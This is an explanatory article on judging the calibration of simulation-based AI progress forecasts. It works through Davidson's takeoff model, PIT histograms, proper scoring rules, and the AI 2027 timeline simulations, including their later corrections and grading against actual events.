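# Calibrating AI progress forecasts built from simulated scenarios

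## Sampled AI futures and what it means for a forecast to be calibrated

A forecast of AI progress usually estimates the year in which AI systems will be able to do some kind of work, such as all the programming at an AI company. Because nobody knows that year, careful forecasters give a probability distribution, such as a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Some forecasters obtain the distribution by Monte Carlo simulation. They write a mathematical model of how AI develops, run it thousands of times under different assumptions, and count how many runs reach the milestone by each year.

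If 70% of a model's simulated runs reach an AI milestone by 2035, a forecast of a 70% chance is only as reliable as the model. Forecasters commonly adjust such figures before publishing them. Statisticians can judge these adjustments by calibration, which means that events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

### From a model to a count

Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff" is a well-documented example, though its numbers date from June 2023. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. His model runs on computation. Training an AI system takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and better algorithms get more out of each one, so Davidson combines the two into a quantity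 he calls effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks once the largest training run reaches 10³² effective operations, and all of them at 10³⁶. At each time step, the model computes the size of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can automate. The automated work adds to economic output and to research on algorithms and chips, all of which enlarge the next training run. Repeating this until the share reaches 100% produces one simulated path of AI progress, called a trajectory, with one arrival date.

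Every number in that account is uncertain, so Davidson gave the parameters a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. For each run a computer picks new values at random. Half the probability lies between the conservative value and the best guess and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread so that equal ratios are equally likely. The draws are also linked. If spending on software research grows quickly in one run, spending on chip research probably does too. Such links make extreme runs more common, because favourable values turn up together, and Davidson suspects that he set them too strong. Finally, the procedure redraws any set of values which implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. (One parameter, the computation needed for full automation, is exempt, because its distribution already allowed for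 this.)

*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the research institute Epoch AI coded the model and ran it on 10,000 samples of the parameters. The 10,000 trajectories form an ensemble, and its raw output is the distribution found by counting them. Of these trajectories, 10% reached full automation of cognitive tasks by the middle of 2029, 20% by 2032.7, 50% by 2043.3 and 80% by 2070.3. At least 10% had not reached it by 2100.

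A single run with every parameter at its best guess may not land in the middle of the ensemble. Davidson's best-guess run gives a takeoff of about five years, while the ensemble's median is about three. He attributes the difference to two causes. First, large gaps between the 20% and 100% thresholds are incompatible with low requirements for full automation, so the median gap among the remaining draws is about 2,000-fold, compared with his best guess of 10,000-fold. Second, the ensemble includes faster runs in which research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave the same warning about the group's own simulation, the AI Futures Model, after newspapers had compared different kinds of summaries of its forecasts.

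Setting every parameter in a simulation to its median doesn't necessarily produce the median outcome, and this isn't specific to AI. Suppose a milestone requires two steps in sequence, and each step is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each step is two years, so a run with median parameters gives four years. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and their median is ten.

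### What more runs can fix

Random draws bring some noise. If a proportion *p* of *N* independent trajectories reaches a milestone by a given year, the standard error of that proportion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If an outcome occurs in 70% of 1,000 simulated trajectories, the standard error of that share is 1.4 percentage points. With 10,000 trajectories, it falls below half a point. More computer time can make this sampling error negligible.

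Suppose the true chance is 50%, because the model omits some delay that will in fact occur. The raw output is then 20 points too high, and increasing the number of trajectories from 1,000 to a million reduces only the sampling noise. Statisticians call this a structural error because it comes from the form of the model, and varying the parameters does not expose it. Davidson lists several possible sources of structural error in his own model: it has no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, it has capabilities improve smoothly as inputs grow, and it leaves out data as an input to training.

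Extra runs also don't correct badly chosen parameter distributions. When Davidson replaced his distribution for the computation that full automation requires, centred near 10³⁶ operations, with one centred near 10³¹, the median date moved from 2043.3 to 2033.7. By comparison, the sampling error in the median of 10,000 runs is on the order of months, estimated roughly from his quantiles.

Davidson did not publish the raw output as his opinion. He "eye-ball adjusted" it, adding about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, since progress might jump, and lengthening takeoff by about 30% in general for the frictions he had not modelled. In years from 20% to 100% automation, his two distributions compare as follows. (The raw figures cover only the runs that reach full automation by 2100.)

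| Percentile | Raw output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

Davidson's adjustment barely moves the median but spreads out the tails a great deal. Any change to raw output before publication is called post-processing. The AI Futures Project also adjusts its model's output and calls the result an all-things-considered forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, has said that one reason to depart from the model's dates is that the model may be confused or incomplete. Both adjustments seem sensible, but nobody can say from experience whether Davidson widened his distribution by the right amount, because no takeoff has ever occurred. Recalibration is a narrower kind of post-processing that uses past forecasts and their outcomes to bring stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies.

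### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration describes how well forecasts match outcomes over many cases, so it can't be measured from a single forecast. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) describe calibration for yes-or-no events: across all cases given a probability of about 80%, the event should occur in about 80%. For forecasts that give a full distribution, the survey *Forecasting* (2020) uses an equivalent idea, that the outcome should look like a random draw from that distribution.

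A related measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals.

A forecaster can easily be calibrated and nearly useless. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulated weather system. Ten thousand times, a computer drew a current state from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. One imaginary forecaster knew the state each time and issued the correct distribution for the outcome. Another ignored the state and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated, since their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes respectively, but the first forecaster's intervals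 were narrower, with a width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

Gneiting and colleagues call the concentration of a forecast distribution its sharpness, which anyone can compute from the forecasts alone, before the outcomes are known. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the difference between two calibrated forecasters entirely to the information behind their forecasts. A sharp but uncalibrated forecast is worse for planning than no forecast, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accordingly treats such a forecast as untrustworthy. A narrow spread of dates in a simulation is therefore not, by itself, a reason to trust it.

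### Ten forecasts and their PIT values

To check whole distributions, forecasters convert each outcome *x* into its probability integral transform (PIT) value, *F*(*x*), where *F* is the forecast's cumulative distribution. This is a number between 0 and 1. If a forecaster gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and it arrived on the last day of that year, its PIT value is 0.30. With an ensemble, the PIT value is roughly the share of trajectories that came in below the outcome. If a forecaster is calibrated, outcomes fall below the 10% quantile a tenth of the time, below the 20% quantile a fifth of the time, and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

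A hypothetical forecaster makes ten predictions of the score the next major AI model will reach on a fixed test. Each prediction is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Forecast | Stated median | Outcome | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 34 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 38 | 48 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 47 | 37 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 45 | 46 | 0.579 |
| 5 | 52 | 47 | 0.159 |
| 6 | 50 | 63 | 0.995 |
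| 7 | 58 | 57 | 0.421 |
| 8 | 60 | 65 | 0.841 |
| 9 | 61 | 48 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 66 | 72 | 0.885 |

In the second case, the outcome lay two standard deviations above the median, and a normal distribution has 97.7% of its probability below that point. Sorting the ten values into five equal bins gives a histogram with counts 4, 0, 2, 0, 4, where an even spread would put two in each. The histogram is U-shaped because too many outcomes landed in the forecaster's tails, which means the distributions were too narrow. The errors average zero, so there is no bias to correct, and their typical size is about 8 points. If the forecaster had used a standard deviation of 8, the same outcomes would have produced a flat histogram, and the 80% intervals would have held eight of the ten outcomes instead of six.

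The same ten outcomes can illustrate the other shapes as well:

| Forecaster | Counts in the five bins | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 5 | 4, 0, 2, 0, 4 | U: too narrow |
| Standard deviation 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Flat |
| Standard deviation 20 | 0, 3, 4, 3, 0 | Hump: too wide |
| Standard deviation 8, medians 8 points lower | 0, 1, 2, 1, 6 | Slope: biased low |

For arrival dates, PIT values cluster near 1 when milestones keep arriving later than the forecaster expected, and near 0 when they keep arriving earlier.

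A flat histogram is necessary for good forecasts but does not guarantee them. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are too low, and the third's are too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset one another, so the combined histogram is almost perfectly flat. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts one kind of AI milestone too early and another too late could look well calibrated.

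Calibration on yes-or-no questions is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which plots how often the event occurred against its stated probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Stated probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst has to group them, and the diagram can depend heavily on the grouping. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger, and found that using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins gave drastically different pictures of the same forecasting method. They propose fitting the best curve that never slopes downward and letting the fit determine the bins. The curve can also be used to recalibrate the forecasts. For one ensemble at Niamey, it rained on 12.5% of the days with stated probabilities between about 17% and 38%, so a user of that record would replace any of those probabilities with 12.5%.

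### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule compresses calibration and sharpness into one penalty per forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out the common ones. For a yes-or-no event with stated probability *p*, and *y* equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is

$$(p-y)^2.$$

The logarithmic score is

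$$-\log p(y),$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability, or the probability density, that the forecast gave to what actually happened. For a number or a date there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

The bracketed term compares the forecast's cumulative probability at *x* with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS is thus a Brier score for the question "will it have happened by *x*?", added up over every possible *x*. For ensembles a second form is handier:

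$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

with *X* and *X′* two independent draws from the forecast. Three trajectories that reach a milestone in 2028, 2032 and 2042 lie on average 5.33 years from an outcome in 2030, and half the average distance between two draws is 3.11 years. The score is 2.22 years.

All three scores are proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. With the Brier score a line of algebra proves it. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and states *p* expects a penalty of

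$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the stated probability, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. Using the absolute difference between *p* and *y* as the penalty would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that proper scores encourage careful assessment as well as honesty.

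To compare two forecasters, one averages each forecaster's scores over the same events and prefers the lower average. In the artificial weather system, the informed forecaster had a mean CRPS of 0.56 and the uninformed one 0.78, a difference that did not show in the PIT histograms. The choice of score still matters, because Waghmare and Ziegel show that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The logarithmic score is infinite if an event occurs to which the forecast gave zero probability. This is a problem for an ensemble, which may happen to contain no trajectory that reaches a milestone in a given year. Gneiting and colleagues regard the CRPS as more robust.

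Dimitriadis and colleagues also split a mean score into parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a constant reference forecast. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that reference. Miscalibration is the difference between the mean scores of the original and recalibrated forecasts, which is how much recalibration could have improved the past score. If miscalibration is small, the forecaster needs better information to improve, because adjusting the probabilities would help little.

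### Enough pairs, and a stable relation between them

All of these checks require verification pairs, each consisting of a past forecast and its outcome, and recalibration needs enough of them to distinguish a real fault from bad luck. Ten pairs are very few. The invented forecaster above had six of ten outcomes inside the 80% intervals, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time. Eight of the ten PIT values fell in the two outermost of five bins, which looks like stronger evidence of a fault because it would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. With four bins, the corresponding figure is about 5%. Because the conclusion depends on the summary chosen, *Forecasting* advises care over the number of bins when the test set is small. If 60 of 100 outcomes fell inside the intervals, there would be little doubt that the forecaster was miscalibrated,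 since the count would be five standard errors below the expected 80.

Meteorologists seldom face this shortage. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lerch, 2017) uses 27,481 wind speed forecast cases from 101 weather stations, most of them from a single year and each checkable within 48 hours. Neighbouring stations share the same weather, so the number of independent cases is smaller, but it is still large. Davidson's distribution for full automation will produce only one verification pair, whenever the event occurs. Full automation arrives by September 2025 in 1% of his trajectories and by a date in 2029 in 10% of them. It had not arrived by October 2026, which shows only that the eventual PIT value will exceed a few hundredths.

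Repeated forecasts of the same event provide less evidence about calibration than forecasts of separate events. Ten yearly revisions of a forecast for one milestone are all scored against the same outcome. Even with a new outcome each year, forecasts made several years ahead cover overlapping periods, so a single surprise can cause errors in several of them. Gneiting and colleagues note that the PIT values of ideal forecasts made *k* steps ahead can depend on one another when they are up to *k* − 1 steps apart.

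The other requirement is stationarity, which here means that the relation between forecasts and outcomes is the same in the future as in the verification pairs. Dimitriadis and colleagues' proof that their reliability curve converges on the true one assumes that all the pairs come from one fixed joint distribution. Their uncertainty bands also assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Using past errors to correct the next forecast requires stationarity. Comparing two forecasters on their past scores requires weaker assumptions, and Waghmare and Ziegel point to a justification that doesn't rely on stationarity.

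Forecasts can be calibrated even when the outcomes grow without limit. In an example from Gneiting and colleagues, the outcome at time *t* comes from a normal distribution with mean *t* and variance 1, and the forecaster issues exactly that distribution. The outcomes are near 10 at the tenth step and near 1,000 at the thousandth, so they have no stable long-run average, yet the PIT values are uniform throughout. If a second forecaster were always 2 units too low, anyone with a record of the errors could correct the forecasts by adding 2, however large the outcomes had become. The same holds for a quantity that grows multiplicatively, such as the research organisation METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that an AI can complete, provided that the ratio between forecast and outcome keeps behaving as it did.

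Rapid growth in AI therefore does not by itself rule out recalibration, but a change in what causes the growth might. In Davidson's simulations, AI's own contribution to research and the economy makes the move from 20% to 100% automation about 2.5 times as fast. If something like that happens, forecast errors from the years when people did nearly all the research would be a poor guide to later errors.

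## AI 2027: a simulated forecast, its adjustment and its later grading

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the programming at a leading AI company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The project published several numerical forecasts with the story, including two Monte Carlo simulations of when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. The authors have since corrected the simulations and repeatedly compared the story with actual events, so there is an unusually full public record of the forecast, its adjustment and its errors.

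### Two simulations of one milestone

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out both simulations. Their milestone is the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

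The first simulation, called time horizon extension, extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time, and works out how long the horizon takes to reach the length that a superhuman coder needs. Each run draws its inputs from lognormal distributions. These are Lifland's:

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
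|---|---|---|
| Time horizon needed | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Further time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Horizons count working time, so ten years means 20,000 hours, and 15 minutes must double about 16.3 times to get there. In 45% of Lifland's runs every doubling takes equally long, which at 4.5 months each comes to 73 months. In another 45% each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that *n* doublings take

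$$4.5\times\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}\ \text{months},$$

or about 37 months in this case. Growth of this kind is superexponential. In the remaining 10% of runs, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

These are all months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the simulation goes through them faster and faster because AI speeds up AI research. Lifland assumed, at the median, that AI multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. In the model, half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes total progress 4.75 times as fast.

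The second simulation, benchmarks and gaps, begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. Lifland gave an 80% interval of September 2025 to January 2031 for when AI would match the best human performance on it. The simulation then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between the benchmark and the real job. Lifland's median for the first gap, longer tasks, was 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress, with an interval of 2 to 144 months. The other gaps were complex codebases (3 months), working without feedback (6), handling several projects (1.4), company-specific skills (1.7), cost and speed (6.9) and everything else (5.5). The draws for the gaps have a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap proves hard to cross, the others probably will too.

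The two forecasters obtained these medians and 80% intervals:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

Jurkovic thought a time horizon of 1.5 months would be enough for a superhuman coder, about one-eightieth of Lifland's ten years, yet both medians from the first simulation fall in 2027. The simulated progress accelerates so steeply that even such a large disagreement about the required horizon makes little difference to the date.

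### From December 2028 to 2030

Lifland gave more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model than to the simpler simulation, but his own median was 2030, at least a year later than that model's December 2028. He worried that the model was confused or incomplete, and the other models and rules of thumb he consulted gave later dates overall. He also expected factors missing from the model to cause delays more often than speedups.

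Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates with the same model, then moved their median from 2032 to 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* lists their reasons, which were more concrete: governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, an AI company might lose an important lawsuit, and companies might not give superhuman coders full priority.

Some of these reasons fit badly with the forecast's stated conditions, which excluded government slowdowns. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had not been clear about whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody held AI back. They chose the second for future forecasts. This matters for calibration because, if a government pause delayed the superhuman coder until 2032, nobody could say whether the median of 2030 had been wrong.

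Lifland wrote in the same August 2026 update that 2030 now looked closer to the truth than December 2028. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That AI could replace a company's human researchers, so it would presumably code at least as well as they do. Judged by Lifland's later opinions, the adjustment looked wise in August and like a step in the wrong direction in November, but only the arrival of a superhuman coder can settle whether it was right.

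### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the simulations. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors' full answer, rejects most of the critique but concedes several mistakes. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding them.

Titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. The formula above never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings are added. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, even without counting AI's help with research. The date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would reach an infinite horizon just as soon.

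The authors replied that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This answers the objection about nanosecond starting horizons, but it doesn't show that doublings get easier. They gave two arguments that doublings do. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and if it arrives after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially. Second, long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that acquires these skills should improve at many long tasks at once.

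Both arguments have some force, but neither establishes when the acceleration begins, and a forecast for the next few years depends on that. Lifland tried to check the 10% figure against his intuitions as a programmer, making his estimates before working out what they implied. His estimates for tasks of hours and weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the last, while those for weeks and years implied 30% less. By his own account, the curve is too aggressive at short horizons, which AI passes through first, relative to long ones.

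Titotal also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that lacks both a strong theory and a record of success, and pointed out that many different curves fit METR's past data. The authors agreed about the curves, but answered that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI anyway, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of building the model, but it doesn't make the simulated percentages calibrated.

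### Two faults in the simulations

Titotal's most productive test was a backcast, which runs the model backwards from 2025 and compares the result with history. The backcast implied, absurdly, that past research had been slower with AI than it would have been without it. A hindcast would be a stricter test because it uses only the data available at the earlier date, whereas the authors chose their inputs knowing what had happened since.

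The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the research multiplier between its starting value of 1.1 and final value of 8.5. Halfway through, the code took the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives a halfway value of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The effect on the date is easy to estimate. The median run needed roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate. If *v*(*p*) is the multiplier after *p* of those months, total progress runs at (1 + *v*)/2 times the 2024 rate, so the calendar time is

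$$T=\int_0^{60}\frac{2}{1+v(p)}\,dp.$$

The faulty version, *v* = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^(*p*/60), gives 31 months, and the intended one, *v* = 1 + 0.1 × 75^(*p*/60), gives 39. In the authors' full simulation, the correction moved the median by nine months. The backcast was so revealing because the faulty multiplier drops below 1 within three months when run backwards, whereas the intended one always stays above 1.

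The other large fault was that the simulations left out diminishing returns to research. Lifland fixed this in May 2025 after comments from Peter Johnson, before titotal's critique appeared. In the new version, each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, so going from two units to four brings only as much as going from one to two. Lifland and Jurkovic report that this change alone delayed the median by 13 months in the time horizon extension model and by 8 months in the benchmarks and gaps model. With several smaller changes, the medians became February 2029 and March 2030, respectively.

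Correcting the interpolation as well moved the median for time horizon extension to November 2029, more than two years later than the original August 2027. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### Widening in place of repair

A forecaster who suspects unknown errors in a model can widen its distribution, as Davidson did with his takeoff forecast. In this case, widening alone could not have lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 to 30%. As long as the median is August 2027, half of the probability falls before that date, so the chance is at least 50% at any width. To get to 30%, the forecaster has to move the median later.

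The original distribution was so wide that a single outcome could hardly have exposed the fault. A lognormal curve fitted roughly to its published quantiles puts the corrected median date, November 2029, near the 68th percentile. If a superhuman coder arrived on that date, the PIT value under the faulty forecast would be about 0.68, which is too ordinary to suggest an error.

Lifland had already moved his median to 2030, which was about the right amount if the repaired model is the standard. The May repairs moved the benchmarks and gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. But he could not have known from the possibility of bugs alone which way fixing them would move the forecast. One of the May changes, which gave software a larger share in AI progress, made both medians slightly earlier.

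Moving the final date also leaves the trajectories wrong. Halfway through, the median multiplier is still 3.06 when it should be 1.87, so anyone who later measures how much AI speeds up research and looks for matching trajectories will pick the wrong ones. An allowance for undiscovered errors should shrink as people find errors, or the same errors will be counted twice. Lifland seems to have accepted this by August 2026, when he applied a smaller allowance to the successor model because he considered it better tested.

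### The story is not the simulation

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than the median of either of Lifland's simulations. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the first footnote's statement that the story "depicts something like our mode", meaning the single most likely date. The mode comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. The most likely years in Lifland's two simulations were 2026 and 2027.

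The story's dates come from early 2024, when the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 for human-level AI. He moved his median to 2028 shortly before publication, mainly because he found the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convincing, but the story's dates did not change. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that shifting the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, and that the timelines forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Grading the story therefore does not grade the simulations, which gave substantial probability to later dates.

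Lifland also described a trap in writing any such story. Suppose some drastic surprise has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the likeliest next step will leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in 24 months is

$$1-0.97^{24}\approx 0.52.$$

If one kind of surprise has a 3% chance of happening each month, the probability of two years without it is 48%. That uneventful story is still the most likely single path, because a path with one surprise in a particular month has a probability of only 1.5%, but the many paths with surprises are more likely in total. With five independent kinds of surprise, each with a 3% monthly chance, the probability of two years without any falls below 3%. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* had probably ended up with too few surprises.

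This can make a story's dates too early or too late, depending on the surprises, since a war would delay AI and a research breakthrough would bring it forward. A simulation avoids this problem by drawing events at random, but only from those its authors included. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulations assumed no large catastrophes, government slowdowns or serious supply disruptions.

### Grading the story

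Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published the first grades in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which compares the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the story's pace and 0.5 if it is half as fast. For example, if a quantity doubles every four months in the story but every six months in reality, the multiplier is 0.67.

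| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The SWE-bench score started at 72% and rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. AI's contribution to software research was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. Most of the story's qualitative predictions were on pace.

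The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depended on the comparison curve. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, chosen to match the story's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the *AI 2027* website. The authors had drawn the website curve with a simpler formula, not the simulation. The formula was meant to make each doubling of the horizon 15% easier than the last, but a coding error applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, so the curve climbed too fast in 2025. Against this faulty curve, a forecast that was on track looked about 50% too fast.

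The overall pace also depended on how the multipliers were averaged. The authors got between 58% and 66% by averaging within categories of prediction first, and they settled on about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category prevents a topic with many predictions from dominating, and the authors consider it the better indicator, but it also gives a category with one or two predictions as much weight as a category with many.

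In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. By then the authors had dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been a conspicuous miss. Because the later grade covers different predictions, the rise from 65% is not a clean measure of AI speeding up.

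### Dividing by the pace

Kokotajlo uses these grades as a forecasting method: write a detailed story, wait, measure how fast reality is following it, and stretch the rest accordingly. Let the story begin at time *t*₀ and reach some milestone at time *S*. If reality covers the story at a constant pace *r*, then by time *t* it has got as far as the story's date *t*₀ + *r*(*t* − *t*₀). Setting this equal to *S* gives the corrected date:

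$$t_{\text{milestone}}=t_0+\frac{S-t_0}{r}.$$

One can also start from today by finding the date in the story that matches the present and dividing the story's remaining time after that date by *r*. This gives the same answer if the pace is constant.

AI 2027's scenario reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication in April 2025, and superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication.

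| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | February 2026 estimate | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | July 2026 estimate | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported a range of late 2027 to mid-2029 for a pace of 65%. For coding automation, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and early 2028 at 60%, while the formula gives August 2027 and March 2028. The highest and lowest averages from February, computed from the same predictions, are 11 months apart for coding automation and 17 months apart for superintelligence.

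AI 2027 depicts a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in March 2028, which is between the medians of Lifland's two original simulations. Progress could therefore lag well behind the scenario without showing that the simulations were too fast or giving much support to his later date of 2030.

The formula applies a single, constant error factor to every metric. The grades contradict the assumption that one factor fits all metrics, since revenue grew faster than forecast while SWE-bench scores hardly moved. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 made similarly uneven errors. They predicted a final SWE-bench score of 88% for the year, when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

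Averaging paces that differ also biases the result towards early dates. If one metric runs at half the scenario's pace and another at full pace, their average of 0.75 moves a milestone from month 21 to month 28. Applying each pace separately gives months 42 and 21, which average 31.5.

Adding more metrics helps less than one might expect, because they all reflect the same few companies, budgets and models over the same period. If every pair of *n* metrics has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as

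$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent metrics. Twenty metrics with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. The correlation here is unknown, but there has been only one stretch of AI history since April 2025, and every metric comes from it.

The assumption of a constant pace is even more doubtful. If the pace was 75% until mid-August 2026, reality had by then reached about 11 April 2026 in the story, a little under nine months before the story's coding automation. Coding automation would then come in May 2027 if the pace rose to 100%, or in January 2028 if it fell to 50%. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect a constant pace, since they thought the growth of computing power and of the research workforce would slow. After allowing for this with their newer model, they moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the simple calculation little weight,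 and it moved his forecast for coding automation one month earlier.

In November 2026, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded from METR's rough estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The AI 2027 scenario reaches that level five months later. In August, even under the most aggressive of their model's distributions, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

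A constant pace of 75% would have put reality in the story's June 2026 at that point, five months behind. The two figures measure different things, and METR's estimates are very uncertain, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But AI's contribution to research, which drives the story's acceleration in 2027, had been one of the slowest measures in both the February and August gradings. If the November estimate is even roughly right, dividing by the pace would have lengthened the forecast just as this contribution, the forecast's most important quantity, was moving ahead of the story.

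## Weather ensembles: correcting bias and spread from an archive of past forecasts

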